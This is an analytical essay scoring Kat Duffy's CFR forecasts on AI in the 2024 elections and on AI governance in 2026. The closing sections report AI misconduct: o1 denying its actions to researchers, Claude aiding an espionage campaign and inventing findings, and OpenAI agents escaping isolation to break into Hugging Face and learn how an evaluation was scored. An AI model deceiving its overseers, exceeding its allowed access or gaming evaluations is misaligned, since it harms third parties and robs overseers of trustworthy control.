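# Kat Duffy's year-ahead forecasts on AI and geopolitics at the Council on Foreign Relations

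## Who made the forecasts, and how they can be judged

Kat Duffy is the senior fellow for digital and cyberspace policy at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a foreign policy think tank in the United States. In December 2023, she and Kyle Fendorf, a research associate at CFR, published a forecast of digital threats to the 2024 elections. In January 2026, she published another forecast, alone, on how governments would handle artificial intelligence (AI) in the coming year. It covered which new rules would take hold and who would be responsible for the actions of AI systems that work with little human direction. Both forecasts are a few hundred words long and written for general readers.

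The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), founded in 1921, is a think tank and membership organization that publishes the magazine *Foreign Affairs*. According to its *Living Our Values*, CFR takes no institutional positions, so credit and blame for a forecast go to the people who signed it.

### The authors

Duffy's background is in human rights and internet policy. According to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) profile *Kat Duffy*, she began her career in Colombia with the UN refugee agency. She has a law degree from the University of Michigan. At the State Department and in nonprofit organizations, she oversaw more than $100 million in aid and philanthropy for democracy and rights programs, with a focus on digital rights and on holding technology platforms to account. She also served for five years on the board of the Global Network Initiative, which helps technology companies protect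 users when governments press them to hand over data or take down content. Just before joining CFR, she ran a task force on online trust and safety at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.

Duffy's duties at CFR include writing for its Net Politics blog and overseeing its Cyber Operations Tracker, a database of state-backed hacking, according to *CFR Welcomes Kat Duffy as a Senior Fellow*. She also directs a CFR program on AI deployment. CFR's *Lead AI* page gives the program's premise, that decisions about deploying AI are decisions about governance, and lists the MacArthur and Hewlett foundations among its funders. Duffy's 2026 forecast covers much the same subject, so she is predicting that her own field will matter a great deal. Think tank forecasters often do this, and it is a reason to check the details of her forecast.

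Fendorf worked in the same part of CFR. Lawfare's *Kyle Fendorf* page lists him as a research associate in CFR's Digital and Cyberspace Program, which Adam Segal directs. Fendorf wrote updates to the Cyber Operations Tracker, including one under his own name in March 2024, and shared the byline on most of what Duffy published with CFR that year.

### What they published, and when

The election forecast is one of five short pieces, each with an interactive graphic, in *Visualizing 2024*, a year-end collection by Duffy, Liu and colleagues. The other four cover American economic influence in Asia, Chinese investment in foreign ports, the European far right and migration to the US border. The 2026 forecast is Duffy's essay "Governing AI Systems in 2026: Two Tracks, No Map," on which Fendorf is not credited. It appears in *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, in which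 six fellows, including McGuire and Duffy, each cover a part of AI policy and do not all agree.

These two pieces do not appear to be installments of a yearly column. CFR promoted its forecasts for 2025 in a newsletter, *The Year Ahead*, with pieces on elections, summits, anniversaries and Africa, none of which carries Duffy's name. CFR's president, Michael Froman, also asked a group of fellows what they would be watching, but his *What We're Watching Around the Globe in 2025* does not name them and mentions AI only in passing. No titled item in CFR's list of 2024 publications looks like a forecast by Duffy for the following year, although some December entries have no title, so a little doubt remains. The "Visualizing" format continued without her, and *Visualizing 2026* is by five other CFR experts, including Crebo-Rediker and Steil.

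Most of what Duffy and Fendorf wrote together covers past events. It appeared in "Cyber Week in Review," a digest of technology news on the Council on Foreign Relations' *Net Politics* blog. Duffy signed the digest alone in January and February 2024, and Fendorf joined her in March. In the last issue of that year, Duffy and Fendorf (2024), in *Cyber Week in Review*, covered the Supreme Court's decision to hear the TikTok case and a report by the House of Representatives' task force on AI, among other items, and announced a break until early 2025. The digests show that the two followed the subject week by week through the election year, but as news summaries they contain no forecasts to score.

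### Two articles on personal data

Two joint articles from 2024 on the trade in Americans' personal data give a better idea of how Duffy and Fendorf reason about risk.

They made the main argument in April, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *In the Age of AI, Personal Data Security Is National Security* (2024). American companies collect, buy and resell vast amounts of personal data, and the United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law to restrain them. A foreign government can therefore buy much of the data it would otherwise have to steal. AI increases the risk because developers want more data, which expands the market, and because new models may make it possible to infer things from that data that nobody can foresee.

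Chinese electric cars are the test case. Washington has tariffs to deal with cheap competition and equipment rules to protect critical infrastructure, but very little that deals with data. In February 2024 the Biden administration stretched its existing powers. The Commerce Department opened an inquiry into internet-connected vehicles from six countries, the first time it had applied the underlying executive order to a whole class of products instead of a single company. A separate order limited bulk sales of certain sensitive data, such as genomic records and the locations of military personnel, to the same six countries. Ordinary commerce in data continued. General Motors had for years passed records of individual drivers' trips, speed and braking to the data broker LexisNexis, and only announced that it would stop after the *New York Times* exposed the practice. Duffy and Fendorf concluded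 that Congress should pass a federal privacy law so that presidents no longer have to improvise.

On September 23, the Commerce Department proposed rules against Chinese and Russian technology in connected vehicles, with software bans starting in model year 2027 and hardware bans in model year 2030. *To Drive National Security, Secure Supply Chains and Personal Data* lists only Fendorf as author on its own page, but the Council on Foreign Relations also includes it in its list of Duffy's work. The article praises the rules for targeting the parts that connect a car to a network, and for acting before Chinese equipment is widespread. The government had waited too long to act on the telecommunications company Huawei, and removing its equipment from American networks cost billions. The article repeats the complaint from April that a government that can't get drivers' data through the car can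 still buy it from a broker.

The method is to take a known weakness, ask how AI makes it worse, and check whether the authorities have a suitable tool. Duffy and Fendorf had used it in the election forecast, and Duffy uses something close to it in 2026. It is a sensible way to find out where trouble will come from, but it is much less help in predicting how bad the trouble will be or when it will arrive. In the April article, the authors predict that the data market will keep growing and that the range of national security risks will grow with it. Economists can measure the market, but there is no unit for measuring the range of risks.

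### Four kinds of statement

Both forecasts are hard to judge in the same way. Much of their text describes the past or gives advice, and marking those parts right or wrong makes no sense. The statements about the future are scheduled events, directional predictions, conditional claims and open questions.

A scheduled event is one whose date is already on an official calendar. Duffy wrote in January 2026 that the European Union's requirements for high-risk AI systems, those in listed sensitive uses such as hiring, would take full effect in August. Anyone can check this in September. A correct forecast would show little skill because the date was already public. It would be more informative if the forecast were wrong, because that would mean lawmakers had moved the date, which someone who writes about how hard new rules are to implement might have foreseen.

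Duffy labels only one sentence in her essay as a prediction, and it gives the direction of a change but not its size. She expected "model welfare," the question of whether AI models have interests that deserve moral concern, to be to 2026 what artificial general intelligence had been to 2025. Presumably she meant that it would be the main subject of debate in AI policy. A scorer can check this by choosing something to count, such as news coverage or company policies, and comparing the two years.

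Conditional claims are harder to judge. Duffy writes that the geopolitical effects will be significant if "major powers diverge" on whether AI systems can bear legal responsibility. If the major powers do nothing about the question in 2026, the claim will not have been tested, and it would be unfair to count it for or against her. If they do diverge, the effects she has in mind, such as investment moving to countries with permissive rules, could take years to appear, and she sets no date for them. For a forecast about a single year, an observer may be able to report only whether the condition came true.

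Duffy ends with two open questions, which cannot be marked right or wrong. One is who bears responsibility for an AI system's actions. It may be a very good question, and a reader can reasonably give her credit for asking it early, but that is credit for her judgment about what matters. However, she introduces the questions by writing that 2026 will force policymakers to confront them, which is a directional prediction and could prove wrong.

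The election forecast is simpler, with no conditional claims or open questions. In it, Duffy and colleagues state how many national elections were due in 2024, warn that several factors together might sharply increase the threat to them, and make a recommendation.

### Scoring one prediction

Even a directional prediction usually needs clarifying before anyone can score it. Duffy, for example, said that 2026 "may be a banner year" in the United States for lawsuits and legislation on the legal status of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. The dispute is whether such an agent could be a "legal actor" with duties, or a "legal person" with rights, as a corporation is.

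Duffy names both lawsuits and legislation, so the obvious way to score the forecast is to count both. A bill counts if a member of Congress or a state legislature introduces it in 2026 and its text would grant, deny or limit the legal status of an AI system itself. A bill declaring that no AI can ever be a person would therefore count, but one that only regulates developers would not. A lawsuit counts if one of the parties asks an American court to decide whether an AI system can hold a right or owe a duty. An ordinary suit against a company over harm done by its chatbot does not count unless the company argues that the chatbot itself is legally responsible.

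Then comes the threshold. A "banner year" must at least beat the year before. That alone is too easy, since a general rise in AI legislation would probably carry this topic up with it, so it seems fair to ask for double. Doubling means little when the numbers are tiny (two bills after one is hardly a banner year), so there should be a minimum as well. With the end of the year as the deadline, the claim becomes:

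> In 2026, US legislators introduce at least ten bills, and litigants file at least five lawsuits, on whether an AI system can itself hold legal rights or duties. Both totals are at least double those for 2025.

This version is worded so that it can be proved wrong. It could also prove half right, if the bills appear but the lawsuits don't, and then it is fairest to report the two results separately.

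Duffy gives no figures for 2025, so the scorer has to count that year too, under the same rules. The comparison is slightly unfair to her, because a few state legislatures, including Texas's, hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years. The thresholds of ten, five and a doubling are also somewhat arbitrary, and Duffy never agreed to them. Ideally she would have set them herself in January, because someone who sets them in December already knows roughly how the year went and can choose thresholds to make her forecasts pass or fail.

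### The missing probabilities

The rewritten claim also drops the word "may," and there is no good way to put it back, because neither forecast gives a probability and "may" could mean a chance of 30 percent or of 80 percent. A common way to grade forecasts is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the banner year never comes, a forecaster who gave it 80 percent scores 0.64 and one who gave it 30 percent scores 0.09. If it does come, they score 0.04 and 0.49. A forecaster who wrote only "may" can claim afterward to have meant whichever probability scores better.

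Because the forecasts give no probabilities, readers also cannot test their calibration, which is whether events a forecaster calls 70 percent likely happen about seven times in ten. Two short essays would be too small a sample for that test anyway. Nor can readers rank Duffy against her colleagues in the 2026 collection, who give no odds on their main predictions either.

Other forecasters commit themselves a little further. For its annual survey of conflicts to watch, the Council on Foreign Relations asks experts to rate thirty conflicts by likelihood and by impact on American interests. In its forecast for 2025, the New Lines Institute gave its scenarios for the war in Ukraine labels such as "moderate probability". Such labels are still vague, but they show which outcomes the forecaster thought more likely. *Ten foreign policy predictions for 2025*, by Leonard and Shapiro at the European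 Council on Foreign Relations (a separate organization), reviews how the previous year's predictions turned out before making new ones.

Duffy's wording gives a weak indication of how confident she was in each forecast. She writes that model welfare "will" be the theme of 2026 and that the year "may" bring a wave of lawsuits and bills. It is reasonable to assume she was surer of the first forecast, and to count a miss on it more heavily against her.

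## The 2024 forecast: AI and influence operations in elections

Duffy and Fendorf begin their part of the collection by Duffy and colleagues by noting that nearly eighty countries, home to nearly four billion people, were due to hold national elections in 2024, and that there would not be a bigger year until 2048. The four billion includes children and others who can't vote. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Digital Risks to the 2024 Elections* (2024) put the number of expected voters at two billion.

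Elections attract influence operations, which are organized and usually covert efforts by a state or group to sway opinion or undermine trust. To map where these were likely in 2024, Duffy and Fendorf looked at where they had already happened. Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, had disclosed more than two hundred since 2017, across more than one hundred countries. Among the countries with elections coming up, the authors named the United States, Mexico and Ukraine as frequent targets. (Ukraine did not vote in the end, because its martial law rules out elections.)

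They then described four developments that might together make the threat much worse. Generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video, was making false content faster to produce and easier to mass-produce. People were using a wider range of platforms. A partisan campaign was hampering researchers who study false information online. And the American election was drawing companies' and governments' attention away from elections elsewhere. Meanwhile, influence campaigns from China, Iran and Russia were growing in scale and sophistication.

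The argument is strongest as a claim about how these risks combine. Cheaply made fakes matter more when there are more places to post them, and even more when fewer people are looking for them and most of those people are watching one country. A reader could accept this while doubting that AI alone would do much damage. Just Security's *Multiple Threats Converge to Heighten Disinformation Risks to This Year's US Elections* made a similar case about the American election alone.

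The remedy was to strengthen "feedback loops" among platforms, researchers, foreign affairs experts and governments. Duffy explained how these work in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Year of AI and Elections* (December 2023). Platforms don't have the staff to watch every country closely, so independent researchers and the US government spot trouble in places the companies neglect and report it to them.

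### What Duffy added in the podcast

Appearing with Yoel Roth, Twitter's former head of trust and safety, Duffy said that AI mattered because anyone could now make audio and video in many languages quickly, cheaply and at scale. Faking a video had once taken training and money. Soon, she said, an app would do it for about $1.99, and middle schoolers would be able to make what had once taken the resources of a state. Some would do it purely for the advertising money.

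Duffy worried mainly about trust in elections, and less about changed votes. She referred to the "liar's dividend," the advantage liars gain once everyone knows that fakes exist, because they can dismiss a real recording as false. Roth was more cautious about AI's power to persuade, and said nobody yet knew whether it would change beliefs better than human propagandists did. Duffy also saw possible benefits. Fact-checkers might work almost instantly, and people might tire of fakes enough to return to carefully vetted news.

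She returned to the subject in "Defending the Year of Democracy," a *Foreign Affairs* article written with Katie Harbath, a former public policy director at Facebook. Its subtitle describes the problem as protecting more than eighty elections from "hostile actors," which emphasizes deliberate attacks rather than people seeking clicks.

### What Meta's data can show

Meta counts networks of fake accounts that work together to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal, which it calls coordinated inauthentic behavior. The data is good evidence that someone has targeted a country on Meta's platforms, but much weaker evidence that a country is safe. If Meta has disclosed no operations in a country, there may have been none, or Meta may not have looked very hard. Duffy and Fendorf feared that some countries were getting too little attention, and a map of disclosed operations will understate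 the risk in those countries.

The definition also leaves out politicians and influencers who spread falsehoods under their own names. A count of networks also does not show how many people they reached. Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024’s Global Elections* that most of the networks struggled to build real audiences. Some used fake likes and followers to look popular.

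Clegg reports that Meta took down about 20 new operations in 2024. The earlier total averages nearly 30 a year, so Meta found fewer than usual in the biggest election year in decades. There may have been fewer operations, or they may have gone elsewhere. Clegg says that several had moved much of their activity to platforms with weaker safeguards, but Meta's numbers don't show which explanation is right. The numbers support Duffy and Fendorf's choice of countries to watch, since Russia was the largest source from 2017 to 2024 with 39 networks, followed by Iran with 31 and China with 11. But those three countries account for well under half of everything Meta had disclosed.

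### How much AI content there was

According to Clegg, Meta's own review found that AI content on politics, elections and social topics made up less than 1 percent of all fact-checked misinformation on its platforms during the year's major elections. Axios' *Elections dodge deepfake threat* (2024) notes that the ratings came from Meta's outside fact-checking partners. The figure therefore covers only what those partners chose to check and could recognize as AI, not everything users saw. Meta also has an interest in reporting a low number. Even if the true share were several times higher, though, AI would still be a small part of the problem.

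In its first study, the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found AI interference in only 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023, according to TechInformed. That summer its researchers confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation and deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) in the British general election and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined, as the IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024) reports. The American campaign had far more, though the final CETaS study called the volume "still relatively moderate", as quoted in Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024). Counting only viral cases is a reasonable way to find the fakes that mattered most, but it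 will miss large numbers of fakes that each reach few people.

The Alan Turing Institute found no conclusive evidence that AI-generated falsehoods meaningfully affected any election result in 2024. In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, Stockwell gives two main reasons: there was little such content compared with other sources of falsehood, such as politicians and influencers, and the people who consumed it often already agreed with it.

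Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined whether AI had made any new deception possible. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, they reviewed all 78 cases of AI use in the 2024 elections that the magazine *WIRED* had collected. In 39 cases, they found no intent to deceive. In one of these, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his voice to speak to voters. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that the content in each of the other 39 cases could have been made without AI for no more than a few hundred dollars, for example by hiring actors or photo editors. The News Literacy Project also found that people used fakes made without AI seven times as often as AI content in the American election.

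The cost estimates don't fully answer Duffy's point about scale, because a few hundred dollars per video is cheap for one but expensive for ten thousand. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that the hard part is getting false content in front of people, which AI does not make any cheaper. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights made a similar argument in February 2024, when it called distribution the leading technological threat to that year's elections, ahead of creation with AI. Its forecast was more accurate on this point than the one by Duffy and Fendorf, who listed generative AI first among four factors but did not rank them. According to Clegg, even the covert networks that Meta caught had made only incremental gains from generative AI.

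There is good reason to distrust these counts, which some people think are too thin to support any conclusion. In *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, Babwah Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025) describe trying to build a full archive of AI use in American campaigns. They asked political consultants for examples and got very few. They then searched Meta's and Google's ad libraries by hand for the small gray label that marks AI use, because the downloadable data does not record it. They ended up with 71 examples. Most of the other databases they mention also had fewer than 100, and they think none comes close to the real total. These gaps are a weaker reason to think that researchers overlooked a fake that changed a national election, because a fake with that much reach would have been hard to miss.

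### The hard cases

In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire got phone calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. A New Orleans street magician made the audio in 20 minutes for $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. This was almost exactly what Duffy had described a month earlier. PolitiFact says the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it, which suggests that cost was not what had been holding people back. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant behind the call $6 million, which may have deterred imitators.

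Duffy and Fendorf's warning about China came true within weeks. *AI-pocalypse Now* (Carr and Köhler, 2024) describes deepfake videos about Taiwan's outgoing president, Tsai Ing-wen, that circulated before the January election. Microsoft called the operation behind them the first case it had confirmed of a state using AI material to influence a foreign election. The videos were quickly exposed as false.

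No other election in 2024 came closer to the outcome that Duffy and Fendorf feared than Romania's presidential election. The little-known nationalist Călin Georgescu won the first round, but the Constitutional Court annulled it in December after the intelligence services described a coordinated campaign for him on TikTok. The intelligence documents were mainly about networks of accounts and paid influencers, so the case is good evidence for what Duffy and Fendorf wrote about influence operations and the spread of platforms, but it provides little evidence about generative AI.

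Duffy's concern about trust also has some support. Stockwell reports that people in Britain wrongly accused a parliamentary candidate of being an AI invention because his or her profile picture looked edited, and that the candidate received online abuse. This resembles the liar's dividend, except that people dismissed a real person as fake rather than a real recording. Stockwell partly blames exaggerated talk about AI threats for creating the conditions for such rumors, which is a problem for anyone who issues warnings. Deepfake pornography also depicted several female British politicians, a possibility Duffy had raised in February 2024 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Governance of Artificial Intelligence, With Kat Duffy*. These individual incidents don't show how far trust in elections fell, if it fell at all.

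### Platforms, researchers and neglected countries

Influence operations were spread across platforms, much as Duffy and Fendorf expected. Clegg said that fictitious videos about the American election, which US intelligence linked to Russia, appeared on X and Telegram rather than on Meta's apps. Most covert networks also ran their own websites, so that no single company could shut them down. Meta has exposed more than 6,000 web domains belonging to the largest of these operations, the Russian campaign Doppelganger, but the operators quickly replaced many of them. Clegg has a motive to point to competitors, but the Romanian case also suggests that operations were spread across platforms.

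The forecast was most accurate about the pressure on researchers and officials. In February 2024, Duffy described its effects on the government in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast. A federal judge had barred many agencies from discussing a range of topics with social media companies. The Supreme Court had suspended the order, but she said agencies were mostly still behaving as if it applied, partly because a congressional committee was sending subpoenas to individual officials. She said the United States might have the only government in the world that thought it couldn't raise these problems with the platforms. The Supreme Court rejected the underlying lawsuit that June because the plaintiffs lacked standing.

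Other parts of the feedback loop then shrank or closed:

- By June 2024 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a leading research group on online manipulation, had lost its founding director and its research manager. Its joint project with the University of Washington, which had monitored the 2020 and 2022 elections, did not cover 2024.
- In December 2024 the State Department closed its Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda, after Congress let its authority lapse.
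- In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking program in the United States. Ratings from that program went into the 1 percent figure, so nobody can repeat the measurement for an American election.

Two of these three came after the 2024 elections and cannot have affected them, but they show that Duffy and Fendorf correctly predicted the direction of change. Researchers have also lost access to much of the platforms' data, as Babwah Brennen and colleagues complain. CETaS wants governments to make platforms share data on harmful campaigns, according to Intersec (2025).

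The claim about neglected countries is the hardest to test. Roth had predicted in the podcast that American voters would get the best protection, because American companies fear American regulators most. Nearly eighty countries were due to vote, and Clegg lists elections in ten countries and for the European Parliament among those for which Meta ran operations centers. Meta also blocked 590,000 requests to its image generator for pictures of American candidates in the month before the US election, and Clegg gives no such figure for any other country. This evidence fits the prediction but does not show that weaker protection harmed anyone elsewhere, and if Meta was not watching a country closely, there may be no record of whether it did.

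### What one mild year can prove

A warning about risk can be sound even if nothing happens. If a disaster has a 20 percent chance of happening each year, most years will pass without one. But 2024 offered many chances for AI fakes to change a result, because so many countries voted. If the chance was 5 percent in each of 78 elections, the chance of a year without a single case would be 0.95 to the power of 78, or about 2 percent. With a 1 percent chance in each election, it would be about 46 percent.

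This treats the elections as independent and assumes researchers would notice a changed result, and neither assumption is quite true. Even so, 2024 is fairly good evidence against AI regularly swinging elections, but weak evidence against it doing so occasionally. Duffy and Fendorf wrote only that threats "may be supercharged," which is compatible with either possibility.

Precautions might also explain the quiet year. Dozens of technology companies, including Meta, had signed an accord in February 2024 to keep deceptive AI content out of elections. But this explanation fits poorly with the rest of the forecast, since Duffy and Fendorf expected trouble because safeguards were getting weaker. A better defense of the forecast is that the damage is slow. The Atlantic Council (2024) compared the risk from generative AI to a cancer rather than a heart attack, and on that view counting swung elections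 is the wrong way to test the forecast.

The technology has also improved since then. In November 2025, CETaS described newer tactics from that year's elections, including attempts to lower turnout and to plant false data for chatbots to pick up. CETaS researchers found AI-enabled information threats in at least 15 major crises between July 2024 and December 2025, according to Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises*.

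### Can AI change minds?

The main reason to expect little from AI propaganda is that political persuasion rarely works. *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a Knight Institute paper, reviews the evidence. One analysis of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, zero effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect. If well-funded professional campaigns have so little influence, a larger supply of fakes should not change much.

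Experiments from 2026 complicate this because chatbots, unlike ads, can hold a conversation. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers. Roth's uncertainty about whether AI could outdo people now looks out of date.

AI persuasion appears to be much weaker when it is covert, however, as influence operations usually are. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) describe an experiment with 3,160 people. Their chatbot quietly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had shifted by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued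 openly. One point could still decide a very close election if a foreign government controlled a chatbot that millions of people used every day, but fake accounts and deepfakes provide far less access. The larger danger, which Duffy and Fendorf did not discuss, may come from chatbots that argue openly with people who are happy to listen.

Before the American midterms of November 2026, most state laws on election deepfakes only required political actors to disclose their use of AI, according to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (April 2026). Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology was then urging platforms to renew their 2024 election commitments.

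## The 2026 forecast: new AI rules and responsibility for AI agents

In her essay for the collection by McGuire and colleagues, Duffy predicted that AI policy would "whipsaw between two tracks" in 2026. One was governments putting new rules into practice, and the other was debate about what autonomous systems mean for law, rights and power. She expected implementation to be messy and the debate to become more urgent as AI agents did more on their own.

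The slow pace of lawmaking makes this plausible. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, but the rules for high-risk systems were not due to take effect until August 2026. By then companies were selling agents that barely existed when drafting began, so officials had to apply the old rules while arguing about the new technology.

### The five laws

Duffy listed five measures that would test governments' ability to regulate AI in practice.

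| Measure | Duffy's date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| China's amended Cybersecurity Law | January 1 | Took effect on that date |
| Illinois's disclosure rule for employers | January | Took effect on January 1 |
| Colorado's AI Act | June | The state repealed it in May and passed a narrower law for January 2027 |
| EU AI Act's high-risk duties | August | The EU postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028 |
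| California's AI Transparency Act | August | Took effect on August 2, and the state rewrote it on September 30 |

Three of the five dates were right, but two of those fell on January 1 and were no longer in doubt. Of the other three, only one was right.

### The European delay

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan, along with hiring, as high-risk uses of AI. The EU postponed the duties for these systems through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the law entered into force on July 27. The duties would have begun six days later, but they now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

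One reason was that the technical standards were late. A company that follows the standards is legally presumed to comply with the Act. Without them, it has to work out for itself what the Act requires. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers updated in October 2026, shows that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard did not come out until October 2026.

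Duffy could have anticipated the postponement, since both deadlines had passed when she wrote and the Commission had formally proposed it in November 2025. She gave August as the date without mentioning the proposal.

She also quoted the wrong fine. Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* that the maximum of €35 million or 7 percent of global turnover is for prohibited practices. The Act sets a maximum of €15 million or 3 percent for breaches of the high-risk duties.

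Most of the Act's other rules took effect on schedule on August 2, and their enforcement began the same day, according to the European Parliament. Companies whose AI generators were already on the market had until December 2 to start marking their output. A ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent also took effect on December 2.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the EU wasted the delay. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive and that the changes are mostly cosmetic, so the EU has only gained time. If she is right, the same complaints will return in 2027. According to Mills, the Commission estimates the extra compliance cost for certain high-risk systems at €23,850 to €40,400 each. That is trivial for a large bank but could be a lot for a startup.

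### The repeal in Colorado

Colorado's 2024 act was the most ambitious American law on Duffy's list. It required companies that use AI in important decisions about people to take steps against algorithmic discrimination. The state had already delayed it once, from February to June 30, 2026. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on April 27.

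Senators then introduced a replacement on May 1, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The House had passed it 57 to 6, and the Senate approved the final version 34 to 1. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) points out that the 2024 act will therefore never take effect.

The new law mainly requires disclosure. From January 2027, a company must notify people when it uses an automated tool that materially influences a decision about, for example, their job, housing or insurance. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the tool's role, and the person can correct wrong data and ask for a human to review the decision. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. Individuals cannot sue under the law, according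 to EPIC, a privacy advocacy group.

This lighter law is not fully settled. The Colorado Attorney General invited comments on draft rules until late October, according to the office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page. A pending lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay the law's start, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

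It is unclear how much Washington influenced this. President Trump had warned states in December 2025 not to regulate AI, and EPIC calls Colorado's act a prime target of his administration. But Polis had his own doubts about state regulation and had publicly supported a ten-year ban on it. By June, other states were increasingly passing AI rules despite the warning, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026). Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a July federal proposal against state AI laws still singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had repealed two months earlier.

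### California, Illinois and China

California's act survived, but Duffy describes what it requires as "content labeling," which suggests something more visible than the law requires. The original version made companies with more than a million monthly users put hidden, machine-readable labels in AI-generated images, video and audio. They also had to provide a free tool for reading those labels and offer users the option of a visible label. The amendment of September 30, whose text CalMatters (2026) has published, removed that option and extended the hidden-label requirement to companies of every size.

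California's rewrite of its AI transparency act seems more like maintenance than retreat, even though it came "just weeks after" the act took effect, as Morrison Foerster describes it in *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). State Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the act, also wrote the amendment and was promoting it the same week the act took effect. Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (2026) reports that Becker had coordinated the act's start date with the EU.

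AI Law Tracker, a compliance website, lists the Illinois law as in effect since January 1. The law amends the state's Human Rights Act and also forbids employers from using AI in ways that discriminate.

China's law is an odd fit for a list of rules that would be hard to implement. Its one article on AI commits the state to supporting research and computing infrastructure, improving ethics standards and monitoring risks. The article places no specific duties on companies. Those duties come from separate regulations, such as China's 2025 rules on labeling AI content.

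Rules requiring companies to disclose information fared much better than rules requiring them to assess and prevent harm. California and Illinois kept their disclosure rules, and Colorado replaced a duty to prevent discrimination with duties to inform people. The EU started most of its transparency rules on time but postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems. Duffy was right that implementation would be the hard part, but she underestimated the difficulty.

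### Was there serious enforcement?

Duffy wrote that the large-scale use of AI would "collide with serious enforcement for the first time." "For the first time" is too strong if enforcement of older laws counts. The Dutch privacy regulator, for example, fined the facial recognition company Clearview AI €30.5 million in 2024.

If Duffy meant laws written for AI, two of her five could not have led to any penalties in 2026 because the relevant duties never took effect. California's act allows fines of up to $5,000 per violation. Piedmont Exedra reported that Meta and Google did not answer when reporters asked in August whether they were complying. Large companies will probably take such a law seriously only if prosecutors count thousands of violations.

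The more serious cases came from state attorneys general. Eight of them sued OpenAI on October 14, after Florida sued in June, as Tech Policy Press reports in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. California sued separately in November over a break-in by OpenAI's agents.

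Claims that a company misled its customers or neglected basic precautions do not depend on any of Duffy's five laws. She was therefore partly right. American states did confront a leading AI company in court, but they are still far from "serious enforcement" of the new rules, and the October and November suits were less than two months old in early December.

### The two figures behind the argument about autonomy

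To show that the second track was more than theory, Duffy cited two cases of AI systems acting on their own. In the first, OpenAI's o1 model denied its actions in 99 percent of confrontations with researchers. That figure covers only the small minority of test runs in which the model had already misbehaved.

The second was a Chinese state-sponsored cyberattack in which AI agents executed "80 to 90 percent of the operation independently." The number comes from Anthropic, whose Claude model the attackers used, and Duffy quotes it correctly. But in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, Anthropic (2025) estimated AI's share of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided at a few important points whether to continue. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the attackers had to check its results. Duffy's colleague Vinh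 Nguyen, writing in the same collection, attributes 80 to 90 percent of "intrusion workflows" to AI, which is closer to what Anthropic meant.

The difference matters for responsibility because someone who picks the victim and approves each major step is in charge of an attack, even if software does nine-tenths of the work. The case is good evidence that AI lets a few people do much more hacking, but weaker evidence that the law needs a new way to assign blame.

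### From edge cases to incidents

Duffy predicted that the edge cases of 2025 "won't remain edge cases for long." In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, reports that the agents had found a way to communicate with one another, although OpenAI had supposedly isolated them. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

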